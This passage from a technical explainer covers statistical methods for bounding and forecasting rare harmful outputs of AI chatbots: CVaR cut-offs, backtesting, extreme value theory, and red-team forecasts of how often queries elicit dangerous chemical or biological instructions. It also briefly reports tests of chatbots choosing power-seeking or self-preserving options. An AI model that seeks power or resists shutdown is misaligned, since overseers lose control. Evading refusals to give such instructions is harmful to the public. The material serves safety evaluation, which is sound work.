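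Bounding every quantile at once can take many more outputs than bounding one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard tool for this, allows the same error in the level at every quantile. With 2,000 outputs and 95% confidence, that error is 0.030. The bound for the 0.99-quantile would then have to use the level 1.020, but levels can't exceed 1, so the method returns the top of the scale. It would need about 18,400 outputs to return anything lower, compared with 299 for a bound on that quantile alone. A bound based on Berk–Jones statistics is tighter near the ends of the distribution, but *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) still criticises bounding the whole distribution for often overestimating risk.

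A bound on CVaR also needs an upper limit on severity. Suppose the scale ends at 100 and the largest of 2,000 severities is 60. With 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of all outputs are worse than that, but the ratings don't show how much worse. If those outputs all had severity 100, they would make up 15% of the worst 1%. The CVaR at level 0.99 is therefore at most 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 100 = 66.

### Choosing a cut-off that limits CVaR

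A developer can also change which outputs users see. Chen and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and use human ratings to choose a cut-off for a machine toxicity score, so that the CVaR of the human ratings stays below a target.

For each calibration prompt, the model writes many responses, and the method removes those that are badly written or too similar to others. People rate all the remaining responses, which form the candidate set. For a cut-off $c$, the method keeps the candidates with a machine score below $c$ and assigns the prompt the worst human rating among them. If no candidate is left, the model declines to answer and the prompt's rating is 0.

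Raising the cut-off can only add candidates, so the worst rating can't fall. This is true even if the machine score is badly out of line with the human ratings, and it makes the search simple. Starting from the lowest cut-off, the developer raises $c$ for as long as an upper confidence bound on the CVaR stays at or below the target. With $n$ prompts, the bound is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau + z\,\frac{s}{(1-\tau)\sqrt{n}},$$

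where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. To calculate $s$, the developer raises every rating below the τ-quantile to that quantile and takes the standard deviation of the result. In use, the model writes responses one at a time until one has a machine score below the cut-off.

Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but their main theorem is asymptotic. As the number of prompts grows, the probability that the true CVaR is at or below the target approaches 95% or more. The theorem assumes that ratings vary continuously, and it does not establish how many prompts are enough. Versions based on the two bounds for whole distributions hold for any sample size but are more conservative.

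The experiments used 10,000 prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, with 40 responses each from Llama 2 7B. The filters left at most 32 candidates per prompt. The researchers chose cut-offs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, for CVaR at levels 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three versions kept the measured CVaR below the target. The asymptotic version came closest to the target and needed the fewest responses. The number of responses needed fell as the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.57 to 0.78.

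These results support the calculation of the cut-off more than its use with people, because a toxicity model supplied the "human" ratings. With real raters, 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each would require up to 192,000 ratings. The results also don't cover levels above 0.9. If the worst tenth of ratings are spread evenly between 40 and 100, the confidence margin for CVaR at 0.9 is 2.2 points with 6,000 prompts. If only the worst hundredth are spread that way, the margin at 0.99 is 7.3 points, and the normal approximation used to calculate it relies on about 60 prompts.

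A few prompts can also account for most of the extra responses. Suppose that 90% of responses pass the cut-off for 99% of prompts, but only one in a thousand passes for the other 1%. The model then generates about 11 responses per prompt on average, and ten of those come from the 1%. An operator would probably make the model decline after a fixed number of attempts.

The method works with any machine score that the developer fixes before calibration, so the developer could replace a single toxicity score with the 0.99-quantile estimated from the five base classifiers. The guarantee would still cover only the average over the worst prompts, not any particular prompt or type of harm.

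### Combining a few human ratings with many machine scores

Estimating the tail takes many ratings because 99% of them go to outputs outside it. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number needed by adding machine scores for a much larger set of outputs. Prediction-powered inference already did this for means and single quantiles, and QuEst extends it to CVaR and other averages of quantiles.

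Suppose people have rated $n$ outputs, and a judge has scored those and another $N$ outputs from the same traffic. The estimate is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\text{people}} + w\,\bigl(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\text{judge, } N \text{ outputs}} - \mathrm{CVaR}_{\text{judge, } n \text{ outputs}}\bigr),$$

where $w$ is a weight. In a constructed case, the CVaR of the human ratings is 62 for 2,000 outputs. The judge's scores give 55 for the same outputs and 58 for another 100,000. The judge is apparently too lenient, but that cancels out in the difference. The 3-point gap suggests that the 2,000 outputs happened to be milder than usual. With $w$ = 1 the estimate rises to 65, and with $w$ = 0.5 it rises to 63.5.

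Deng and colleagues calculate the weight that gives the smallest variance. In large samples, the variance is then the variance from human ratings alone multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge's estimates on the same outputs. Shen and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no labels has the same form. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so in large samples the result is never less precise than the human ratings alone.

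For the 0.99-quantile, ρ depends on how much the worst 1% of outputs according to people overlaps with the worst 1% according to the judge. If half of the outputs are the same, ρ is about 0.5. In the constructed case, the judge's scores would then reduce the variance by 24%, so 2,000 human ratings would give about the same precision as 2,600 without the judge. A judge that ranks ordinary outputs well but misses disguised recipes would reduce the variance much less, even if its overall correlation with people were high.

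The confidence intervals also rely on large samples, but the worst 1% of 2,000 rated outputs is only 20 outputs. In Deng and colleagues' evaluations of language models, a larger, more expensive model supplied the trusted labels, so those tests don't show how closely the tail of a judge's scores matches the tail of human ratings. QuEst also estimates one figure for all traffic, not a quantile for each output. An operator could use it to compare two versions of a chatbot, but would still need the fitted and calibrated model to decide which individual answers to review.

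## Testing tail estimates on new data

Calibration can bring the estimates to 99% coverage, but it can't show whether they will keep that coverage on next month's outputs or whether the scores make them better than a single fixed number. To check both, a developer needs a test set of rated outputs that weren't used for fitting or calibration. The number of exceedances in the test set measures coverage, and the average check loss, compared with that of the fixed number, measures how much the scores improve the estimates.

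### Splitting the data so that the test resembles use

The random split in the constructed example measures how the model performs on more of the same traffic. In use, the model will have to handle later traffic, new kinds of prompts and probably a newer version of the chatbot.

The simplest change is to split the data by time, fitting on the oldest outputs, calibrating on later ones and testing on the latest. If users changed their behaviour in between, any extra exceedances appear in the test as they would in use. To learn how accurate the estimates remain after a chatbot update, the developer can hold out every output from the newest version.

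Each prompt family should also go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set. A family is a set of prompts built on one template or idea, such as the same trick for getting past a chatbot's refusals, repeated with different chemicals. If a family has five outputs and a random 60% of all outputs go into the fitting set, there is a 97% chance that a test output from that family has at least one of the other four in the fitting set. The model has then been fitted to almost the same scores with almost the same severity, so the test overstates how well the model would do on a new family.

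Near-duplicates that nobody has labelled as a family cause the same problem. The developer can compare the texts, link every pair that is very similar, and keep each linked group together. Chains of links can join outputs that have little in common, so a sample from the largest groups is worth reading.

These strict splits can also overstate the model's error on real traffic. If a third of that traffic consists of popular requests that recur every week, a test with only unfamiliar families underrepresents them. Comparing the results of both kinds of test shows how much the model depends on having seen a family before.

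Fitting and test data need not come from the same source. *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation* (Hult, Zachariah and Stoica, 2023) derives upper limits on a model's future losses that hold whatever data the model was fitted to. These limits require only that the held-out data and the future data be exchangeable. After an update, a developer can therefore test the old estimates on a fresh random sample of the new version's outputs before deciding whether to refit.

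### Counting exceedances

If each of the 2,000 constructed test outputs has a 1% chance of exceeding its estimate, independently of the others, the number of exceedances has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 4.4.$$

A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the estimates if the observed count, or a higher one, would occur at most 5% of the time were the estimates correct. With correct estimates, 28 or more exceedances occur 5.2% of the time and 29 or more occur 3.4% of the time, so the test rejects at 29 or more. Its power is the probability that it rejects estimates that are too low.

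| Rated test outputs | Expected exceedances | Test rejects at | Power, true rate 1.5% | Power, true rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 22% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 29 | 60% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 118 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

With 2,000 outputs, the test almost always catches a model with twice the intended number of exceedances, but it misses a model with 1.5 times the intended number 40% of the time. Roughly 3,000 rated outputs are needed for about an 80% chance of detecting an exceedance rate of 1.5%.

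Passing this test is weak evidence of safety, because the test assumes that the estimates are right unless the count is strong evidence against them. A developer who has to show that the rate is below 1.5% should instead start by assuming that it is 1.5% or higher. A model with a true rate of 1.5% has 20 or fewer exceedances about 3.4% of the time, and 21 or fewer 5.3% of the time. At the 5% significance level, the developer can therefore rule out 1.5% only if the count is 20 or lower. A model with a true rate of 1% has a count that low only 56% of the time.

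The test provides almost no information at level 0.999, where the expected number of exceedances among 2,000 outputs is 2. It rejects at six or more, which gives it a 21% chance of rejecting a model with twice the intended exceedance rate. A count of zero is not reassuring either, since it occurs 14% of the time when the rate is exactly right.

These calculations treat the estimates as fixed, but the conformal adjustment depends on which 2,000 outputs were in the calibration set. Hult and colleagues allow for this by treating every way of dividing the sorted losses between old and new data as equally likely. Under that assumption, correctly calibrated estimates would produce 29 or more exceedances in the constructed test about 10% of the time, instead of 3.4%. Such a count is still a good reason to raise this model's estimates, but it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake in calibrating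 them.

### Using the test set more than once

A developer who picks a model by its test result can no longer trust that result. For example, if 20 hypothetical models all have a true exceedance rate of 1.5%, each has 30 exceedances on average. If their chance errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 counts would be about 20, the number expected from a correct model. Models fitted to the same data share many of their exceedances, so the real effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.8 between the counts, the lowest would still be 25 or 26, low enough for that model to pass.

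The same thing happens more slowly when a developer reads the exceedances, changes the model to fix them, and tests again on the same outputs. The developer should choose between models by cross-validation on the fitting set, then freeze the chosen model, calibrate it and run the test once. If the model fails, testing the next version requires newly rated outputs, so it makes sense to keep some of the rating budget in reserve.

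### Two tests from banking

Banks call this kind of checking backtesting. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) explains that regulators required banks with large trading businesses to estimate the loss they would exceed only 1% of the time, and to hold capital based on that estimate. Up to four exceedances in 250 trading days had no effect on the capital requirement, but regulators considered the model inaccurate if there were ten or more.

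The standard test of the count comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. With $k$ exceedances among $n$ outcomes and an observed rate $\hat p = k/n$, the statistic is

$$2\left[k \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\tau} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{\tau}\right].$$

The test statistic is zero when the observed rate equals $1-\tau$ and grows as the two move apart. A 5% test rejects the estimate when the statistic exceeds 3.84. In the constructed test set, this happens when there are 30 or more exceedances. It also happens when there are 11 or fewer, because the test rejects estimates that are too cautious.

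Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that a test on one year of daily data has only a 65% chance of catching a bank that reports its 3% value-at-risk as its 1% value-at-risk. Two years of data raise this to about 90%. Campbell says it takes eight exceedances in one year to reject the bank's figure, but by the test's formula, seven are enough, and requiring eight would leave only a 50% chance of catching the bank.

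The cut-off of 3.84 is a large-sample approximation that fails when exceedances are very rare. At level 0.999 with 2,000 outputs, a count of zero gives a statistic of 4.0 (taking the first term as zero). Kupiec's test would therefore reject a correct model 14% of the time just because no output exceeded its estimate. Exact binomial probabilities, like those in the table above, avoid this problem.

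Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised testing only overall coverage. Exceedances should also be independent, because a model that fails several days in a row is reacting too slowly to a change in risk. Christoffersen's Markov test compares the exceedance rate on days after an exceedance with the rate on other days. In one of Campbell's examples, the overall rate is the intended 5%, but the rate is 20% on the day after an exceedance and 4.2% on other days. With a year of data, the Markov test detected this clustering 56% of the time. The test compares only consecutive days, so it can't detect exceedances that tend to come a week apart.

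### What carries over to AI outputs

Kupiec's test assumes that each estimate was fixed before the outcome was known, which a developer can ensure by freezing the model. The test's other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

The Markov test compares each observation with the one before it, which suits daily trading losses because they have a natural order. If the 2,000 test outputs are a random sample from a month of traffic, neighbouring outputs may be unrelated. The expected number of neighbouring pairs of exceedances is also only 0.2, so the test would have almost no such pairs to analyse. Exceedances among AI outputs are more likely to cluster within prompt families, conversations or users, so the developer should look for clusters there.

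Clusters also make the count less reliable. In an extreme hypothetical case, the test set has 400 families of five outputs, and in each family either all five outputs exceed their estimates or none do. The set then contains 400 independent results instead of 2,000. Even if the estimates were correct, there would be at least 29 exceedances 21% of the time, about six times as often as the binomial calculation implies.

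**Continuous outcomes.** A bank's losses rarely repeat exactly, whereas most severity ratings are 0. Where the chance of any harm is below 1%, the correct 0.99-quantile is 0 and the exceedance rate is below 1%. Suppose 1,000 of the constructed test outputs each have a 0.2% chance of any harm, and the other 1,000 have an exceedance rate of exactly 1%. Outcomes would then exceed correct estimates 2 + 10 = 12 times on average, and Kupiec's test would reject those estimates as too cautious about 46% of the time.

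The one-sided test has the opposite problem here. If the rate in the second half doubles to 2%, the expected total is only 22, and the test detects the error about 9% of the time. Counting only the 1,000 outputs with estimates above 0 raises the power against a 2% rate to about 85%, with the test rejecting at 16 or more exceedances. Developers should report the count separately for outputs with an estimate of 0.

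An exceedance in harm data depends on a rating, whereas a bank knows exactly how much it lost. A second person should therefore check every exceedance, along with a random sample of the other test outputs to find harm that the first rater missed.

### How a poor estimate can pass

Giving every output the same estimate can produce the right number of exceedances. Banks use a similar method called historical simulation, which estimates tomorrow's risk from the losses of the past year or so without adjusting for current market volatility. In Campbell's simulations, where volatility changed over time, Kupiec's test rejected this method in only 11.8% of one-year samples. A test that used several quantile levels at once rejected it in only 14.8%.

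*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares historical simulation with two better-informed models on daily returns of a US stock index future from 2008 to 2022. The target was the 1% quantile of returns, which corresponds to the 0.99-quantile of losses. The paper's calibration test uses a regression to check whether the forecasts need rescaling, so it is stricter than a simple count. The test rejects a model when the p-value is below 0.05. The last column compares each model's loss with that of the best single constant, 5.579.

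| Model | Calibration p-value | Average check loss | Reduction from the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, uses prices within the day | 0.003 | 4.018 | 28% |
| GARCH, uses daily returns | 0.006 | 4.089 | 27% |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 8% |

The only model that passed was the worst predictor. Dimitriadis and Puke explain this by splitting the loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

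Miscalibration is how much a linear correction of the forecasts reduces their loss. Uncertainty is the loss of a constant forecast, and discrimination is how much lower the loss of the corrected forecasts is. HAR was less well calibrated than historical simulation, with a miscalibration of 0.270 compared with 0.077, but it had better discrimination, at 1.831 compared with 0.543. For harm estimates, this means a failed coverage test is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer can recalibrate a model that separates dangerous outputs from harmless ones, but recalibration can't add information missing from the scores.

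### Check loss as a measure of skill

A model's skill is the share by which it reduces the held-out check loss of a constant:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average check loss of the model}}{\text{average check loss of the constant}}.$$

A skill of 0 means that the five classifiers did no better than the constant, and a negative value means that they did worse. The constant should come from the fitting outputs, because taking it from the test set, as in the comparison of the financial models, gives it a small advantage.

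The table shows a constructed test set in which the constant is 30. The model's estimate is 0 for low-scoring outputs and 60 for high-scoring ones.

| Outputs | Scores | Severity | Loss per output, constant | Loss per output, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,881 | low | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 19 | low | 20 | 0.10 | 19.80 |
| 80 | high | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 19 | high | 60 | 29.70 | 0 |
| 1 | high | 90 | 59.40 | 29.70 |

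The constant and the model both have exactly 20 exceedances, so no test of the count can distinguish them. All of the constant's exceedances are among the 100 high-scoring outputs, so its coverage there is only 80%. The constant's total loss is 1,189.9 and the model's is 429.9, which gives the model a skill of 64% relative to the constant.

The skill estimate needs an uncertainty interval. Both losses come from the same outputs, so the developer should calculate the difference between them for each output. The average difference is 0.38 with a standard error of 0.079, and the 95% interval for the skill is about 48% to 80%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from 39 of the 2,000 outputs, the ones at 20, 60 and 90. If the outputs come in families, the developer can account for the similarity within each family by resampling whole families many times and recalculating the skill each time.

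The measure has to be the check loss or an equivalent, because other measures favour other targets. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, illustrated this with simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the true expected price had an average absolute error of 0.97, while a "pessimist" who always predicted 0.05 had 0.96. The pessimist scored better because absolute error favours the median, which was far below the mean. If a developer compared upper-quantile models by absolute error, the model with estimates closest to the median would tend to score best, and for most chatbot outputs the median is 0.

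Gneiting calls a scoring function strictly consistent for a quantile if its expected value is smallest at that quantile and nowhere else. The check loss has this property, so a developer can rank quantile estimates by their average check loss on held-out data. No scoring function is strictly consistent for CVaR on its own, so a developer can't rank CVaR estimates this way. Gneiting's *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (2011) also connects the quantile level to how bad each kind of error is. With the check loss, 0.99 is the right level if underestimating severity by a point is 99 times as bad as overestimating it by a point.

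The check loss is one of many consistent functions. Replacing the severity $y$ and the estimate $q$ in it with $g(y)$ and $g(q)$, for any increasing function $g$, gives another. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) warns that the ranking of imperfect forecasts may depend on which function is used, but shows that all these functions are mixtures of simple ones. For a quantile, each simple function penalizes an estimate only when the estimate and the severity are on opposite sides of a single threshold $t$, and it weights the two kinds of error as Quanting does.

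A developer can plot the average of this error against $t$ for two models. If one model's curve is lower everywhere, that model is better under every consistent function. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how the estimates will be used. For an operator who sends a reviewer every output with an estimate above 50, the relevant part of the plot is around $t = 50$.

### Rating more of the high-scoring outputs

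Stratified sampling spends fewer ratings on harmless outputs than a random sample does. It divides the traffic into groups by score, rates a larger share of the high-scoring group, and then weights each group by its share of the traffic. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of all outputs, and $k_h$ of its $n_h$ rated outputs are severe, the estimated rate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

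In a constructed example, 95,000 of 100,000 outputs have low scores and 5,000 have high scores. Severity exceeds 50 in 10% of the high-scoring outputs but in only 19 (0.02%) of the low-scoring ones, so the overall rate is 0.519%. A random sample of 2,000 outputs would estimate this rate with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Rating 1,000 outputs from each group instead reduces the standard error to 0.06 points. A random sample would need about 12,700 ratings to reach the same precision.

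The danger is in the low-scoring group, where each rated output represents many unrated ones. The table compares three ways of dividing the 2,000 ratings, assuming that 10% of the rated high-scoring outputs are severe.

| Rated, low / high | Outputs each low-scoring rating represents | Estimate if no low-scoring output is severe | Estimate if one is | Severe low-scoring outputs that zero findings can't rule out |
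|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 / 100 | 50 | 0.50% | 0.55% | 0.15% of traffic |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 95 | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.28% of traffic |
| 100 / 1,900 | 950 | 0.50% | 1.45% | 2.8% of traffic |

The last column is a 95% upper limit. With only 100 low-scoring ratings, finding a single disguised poison recipe nearly triples the estimate. Finding none is more likely and more misleading, because the usual standard error for that group is then zero, even though severe outputs that the classifiers missed could make up as much as 2.8% of all traffic. An even split is close to the best choice here, but the developer can't know that before learning how rare harm is in each group, so a large low-scoring sample is safer at first.

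Stratified sampling helps much less when the aim is to count exceedances. If the estimates are right and ties are rare, every group has an exceedance rate of about 1%, so high-scoring outputs are no more informative than others. With 1,000 ratings from each group, the standard error of the overall exceedance rate would be 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for a random sample of 2,000. The extra ratings of high-scoring outputs do help test coverage within that group. A random sample would include about 100 of these outputs, with one expected exceedance among them. The stratified sample includes 1,000, with ten expected exceedances, which is enough for the 85% power calculated earlier for detecting a doubled rate.

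## Harms rarer than the data contain

Of the 6,000 fitting outputs in the constructed example, about 60 lie above the 0.99-quantile of severity, about six above the 0.999-quantile, and possibly none above the 0.9999-quantile. To estimate quantiles this high, a developer has to extrapolate the tail beyond the observed ratings. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, provides formulas for this. Researchers have also used it to estimate the probability that a language model answers a given query harmfully, which is often too small to show up in ordinary testing.

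### Extending the tail of severity

The usual method starts from a high threshold, such as the 95th percentile, and models only how far severities lie above it. Under mild conditions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough. The share of excesses larger than $z$ is then

$$\left(1 + \frac{\gamma z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape γ sets how slowly the tail thins out. At γ = 0 the formula becomes $e^{-z/\sigma}$, the exponential distribution. Solving for the severity gives the quantile at any level τ above the threshold's level $\tau_0$:

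$$q_\tau \approx q_{\tau_0} + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau_0}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right].$$

Suppose the 95th percentile of constructed severities is 40 and the scale is 10. For the 99.9th percentile, the ratio in the brackets is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. With a shape of 0.1, $0.02^{-0.1}$ is 1.479, so the estimate is 40 + 100 × 0.479, or about 88. With a shape of 0.3, the estimate is about 114. The table gives the results for five shapes.

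| Shape | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Upper limit of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 53 | 63 | 68 | 73 |
| −1/6 | 54 | 69 | 79 | 100 |
| 0 | 56 | 79 | 102 | none |
| 0.1 | 57 | 88 | 126 | none |
| 0.3 | 61 | 114 | 222 | none |

The 99th percentile hardly depends on the shape, so severities around that level are of little use for determining which shape is right. But the 99.99th percentile can range from 68 to 222 depending on the shape.

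A severity of 114 is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The curve that gives the more plausible estimate of 88 has the same fault, since it puts about 0.05% of all outputs above 100. A distribution with a shape of zero or more has no upper limit. A negative shape limits severity to $q_{\tau_0} + \sigma/|\gamma|$, so in this example the shape must be −1/6 or lower to keep every severity within the scale. Replacing estimates above 100 with 100 does not repair the fit, because a shape that is too high also inflates the estimates below 100. With a shape of −1/6, the 99.9th percentile is 69 instead of 88.

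Even with a negative shape parameter, the generalised Pareto distribution may fit badly, because it is continuous and raters favour round numbers. If they give the maximum score of 100 to one output in 500, the true 99.9th percentile is 100, whatever value the fitted curve gives.

The formula also can add little precision at levels where there are still some data. Suppose severity had no upper limit and the true shape were 0.1. About 300 of the 6,000 fitting outputs lie above the 95th percentile, so by standard large-sample theory the standard error is about 0.06 for the estimated shape and about 5 points for the estimated 99.9th percentile. Reading the 99.9th percentile directly off the sorted severities has a standard error of about 6 points. Extrapolation is more useful beyond the largest observation, but there the ratings can't show whether the shape was right.

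### Boosting the scale and the shape

So far the scale and shape are the same for every output. Velthoen and colleagues' algorithm, gbex, lets both depend on the inputs, which here would be the five classifier scores.

1. Estimate a moderately high conditional quantile for each output, using only trees that were not fitted to that output. This is its threshold.
2. Keep the outputs with a severity above their threshold, and calculate each excess $z$.
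3. Give all of these outputs the same starting scale and shape, chosen by maximum likelihood.
4. Draw a random subsample. Calculate how a small change in the scale, and in the shape, would change the loss for each output in it.
5. Fit one small tree to the derivatives for the scale and another to those for the shape. Choose leaf values that reduce the loss, shrink them and add them to the current estimates.
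6. Repeat steps 4 and 5. Then put each output's threshold, scale and shape into the quantile formula.

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)\ln\left(1 + \frac{\gamma z}{\sigma}\right) + \ln\sigma.$$

The derivatives of this loss, unlike the gradients of the check loss, depend on the size of the excess, so extreme severities influence the trees more than moderate ones. But a few extreme values can make the fit unstable, so Velthoen and colleagues limit each leaf's step to 1 before shrinking it. They choose the number of rounds by cross-validation on the same loss, because the check loss is useless at levels with almost no data above them.

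Two simulations tested gbex at quantile levels from 0.99 to 0.9995. The first had 2,000 examples and 40 inputs, only one of which mattered. The second had 5,000 examples and ten inputs, and both the scale and the shape of the distribution varied. Setting the threshold at the 80th percentile left about 400 values above it in the first simulation and 1,000 in the second. Over 1,000 repetitions, gbex had a clearly smaller average squared error than two kinds of quantile random forest and a single generalised Pareto distribution that ignored the inputs. At level 0.9995, where only one in 2,000 examples is expected to lie above the quantile, the forests sometimes produced enormous errors.

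Velthoen and colleagues did not include boosting with the check loss in their comparison, so these results don't establish a gain over it. All their simulated distributions also had positive shape parameters, between 0.1 and 0.5, but severity on a bounded scale requires a negative one.

Velthoen and colleagues also applied gbex to about nine years of daily rainfall at seven Dutch weather stations. For three of the stations, they looked at the wettest day on record, when 50 to 67 mm fell. The estimated 99.95th percentile on those days was close to 75 mm, the level at which the Dutch weather service issues its second-highest warning. They conclude that the method could support early warnings, but they fitted the model to all nine years, including those three days, so this was not a test on new data. The fit was also sensitive to the starting values, and they had to begin with one shape shared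 by all seven stations.

A developer with only 300 excesses should probably go further and use one shape for all outputs, letting only the scale vary with the scores. Velthoen and colleagues note that a constant shape is a common assumption because the shape is hard to estimate.

Harm ratings cause a further problem because most of them are 0. The quantile formula assumes that a share $1-\tau_0$ of the outputs lies above the threshold. Suppose that in a low-scoring constructed group only 0.5% of outputs have nonzero severity, and that those severities are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10. The group's 95th percentile is 0, so the formula treats the harmful 0.5% as if they were 5%. It gives a 99th percentile of 16 instead of 0, and a 99.9th percentile of 39 instead of 16. The remedy is to replace $1-\tau_0$ with the actual share of outputs above the threshold, which an ordinary yes-or-no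 model can estimate.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it on a few hundred queries and forecast its highest value among many thousands. The result is again an upper quantile, but of elicitation probability across queries rather than severity across outputs.

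The forecast uses a transformed probability, the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Jones and colleagues assume that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is a straight line, $a\psi + b$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print a minus sign in front of $b$, which doesn't follow from their previous line. A straight line here means that scores above a threshold follow an exponential distribution, which is the generalised Pareto distribution with shape 0. Converting a score back to a probability always gives a number between 0 and 1, so this extrapolation can't produce impossible probabilities.

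Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the elicitation probability that one query in that number exceeds. Suppose that among 1,000 constructed queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from about 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase.

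| Share of queries | $-\log_{10} p$ | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues use the forecast tail to estimate the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query is answered once. The aggregate risk can be high even if every query looks safe. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

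The main tests used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make each forecast, then compared it with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, not just the ten highest. The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

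| Forecast | Average error, straight-line tail | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method is clearly better than the baseline, but its errors are large. An average error of 1.7 means a typical forecast of the highest probability was wrong by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they give developers a false sense of security. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

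In most of these tests, the "harmful answer" was one fixed sentence, or a key word within it, because calculating a model's probability of producing a given text takes little compute. A real answer can convey the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and checking whether the key word appeared anywhere. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. However, the probabilities were probably much higher in this test, since it could detect nothing rarer than one harmful answer in 500, and higher probabilities leave less room for large errors on this scale.

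They also forecast how often a chatbot would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, depending on the instructions a business had given it. For the worst instructions, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Some of these cases were easy because the evaluation set already contained instructions under which the chatbot preferred the bad option. Without those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

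In all the tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, but they did not study how this would affect the forecasts.

### Why the forecasts are usually too high but sometimes far too low

In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains this by splitting the forecast error into parts.

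Part of the overestimate occurs even if the tail is perfectly straight. The method fits a line that predicts the logarithm of each query's rank from its score, then uses that line to find the score at a given rank. Chance variation among the ten highest scores flattens the line, so it reaches one in 100,000 at a higher score. In the constructed table, the score rises by about 0.125 each time $\ln n$ rises by 1. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, a forecast for 100 times as many queries as the evaluation set is too high on average by 2.1 times that amount, or 0.26. The forecast for 100,000 queries would then typically be about 5% instead of the correct 2.1%.

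The shape of the tail adds another error. A tail that thins out faster than a straight line raises the forecast further, and one that thins out more slowly lowers it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using 5,000 prompts to forecast for 50,000. They used ordinary scores, such as the toxicity score from Detoxify, rather than elicitation probabilities. The toxicity score has a maximum, and its forecasts overshot by about three times as much as the fitting error alone would explain. Severity ratings from 0 to 100 could cause the same problem. Forecasts for another score, the total log-likelihood of an answer, were too low on average. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that tails differ greatly between scores and sample sizes, so no single correction will work for all. They also think the economic cost of failures could have a heavier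 tail than any of the scores they examined.

The most dangerous error occurs when the evaluation set contains no example of a rare type of failure. If a share ε of all queries belongs to this type, the chance that $m$ evaluation queries include none while $N$ deployment queries include at least one is

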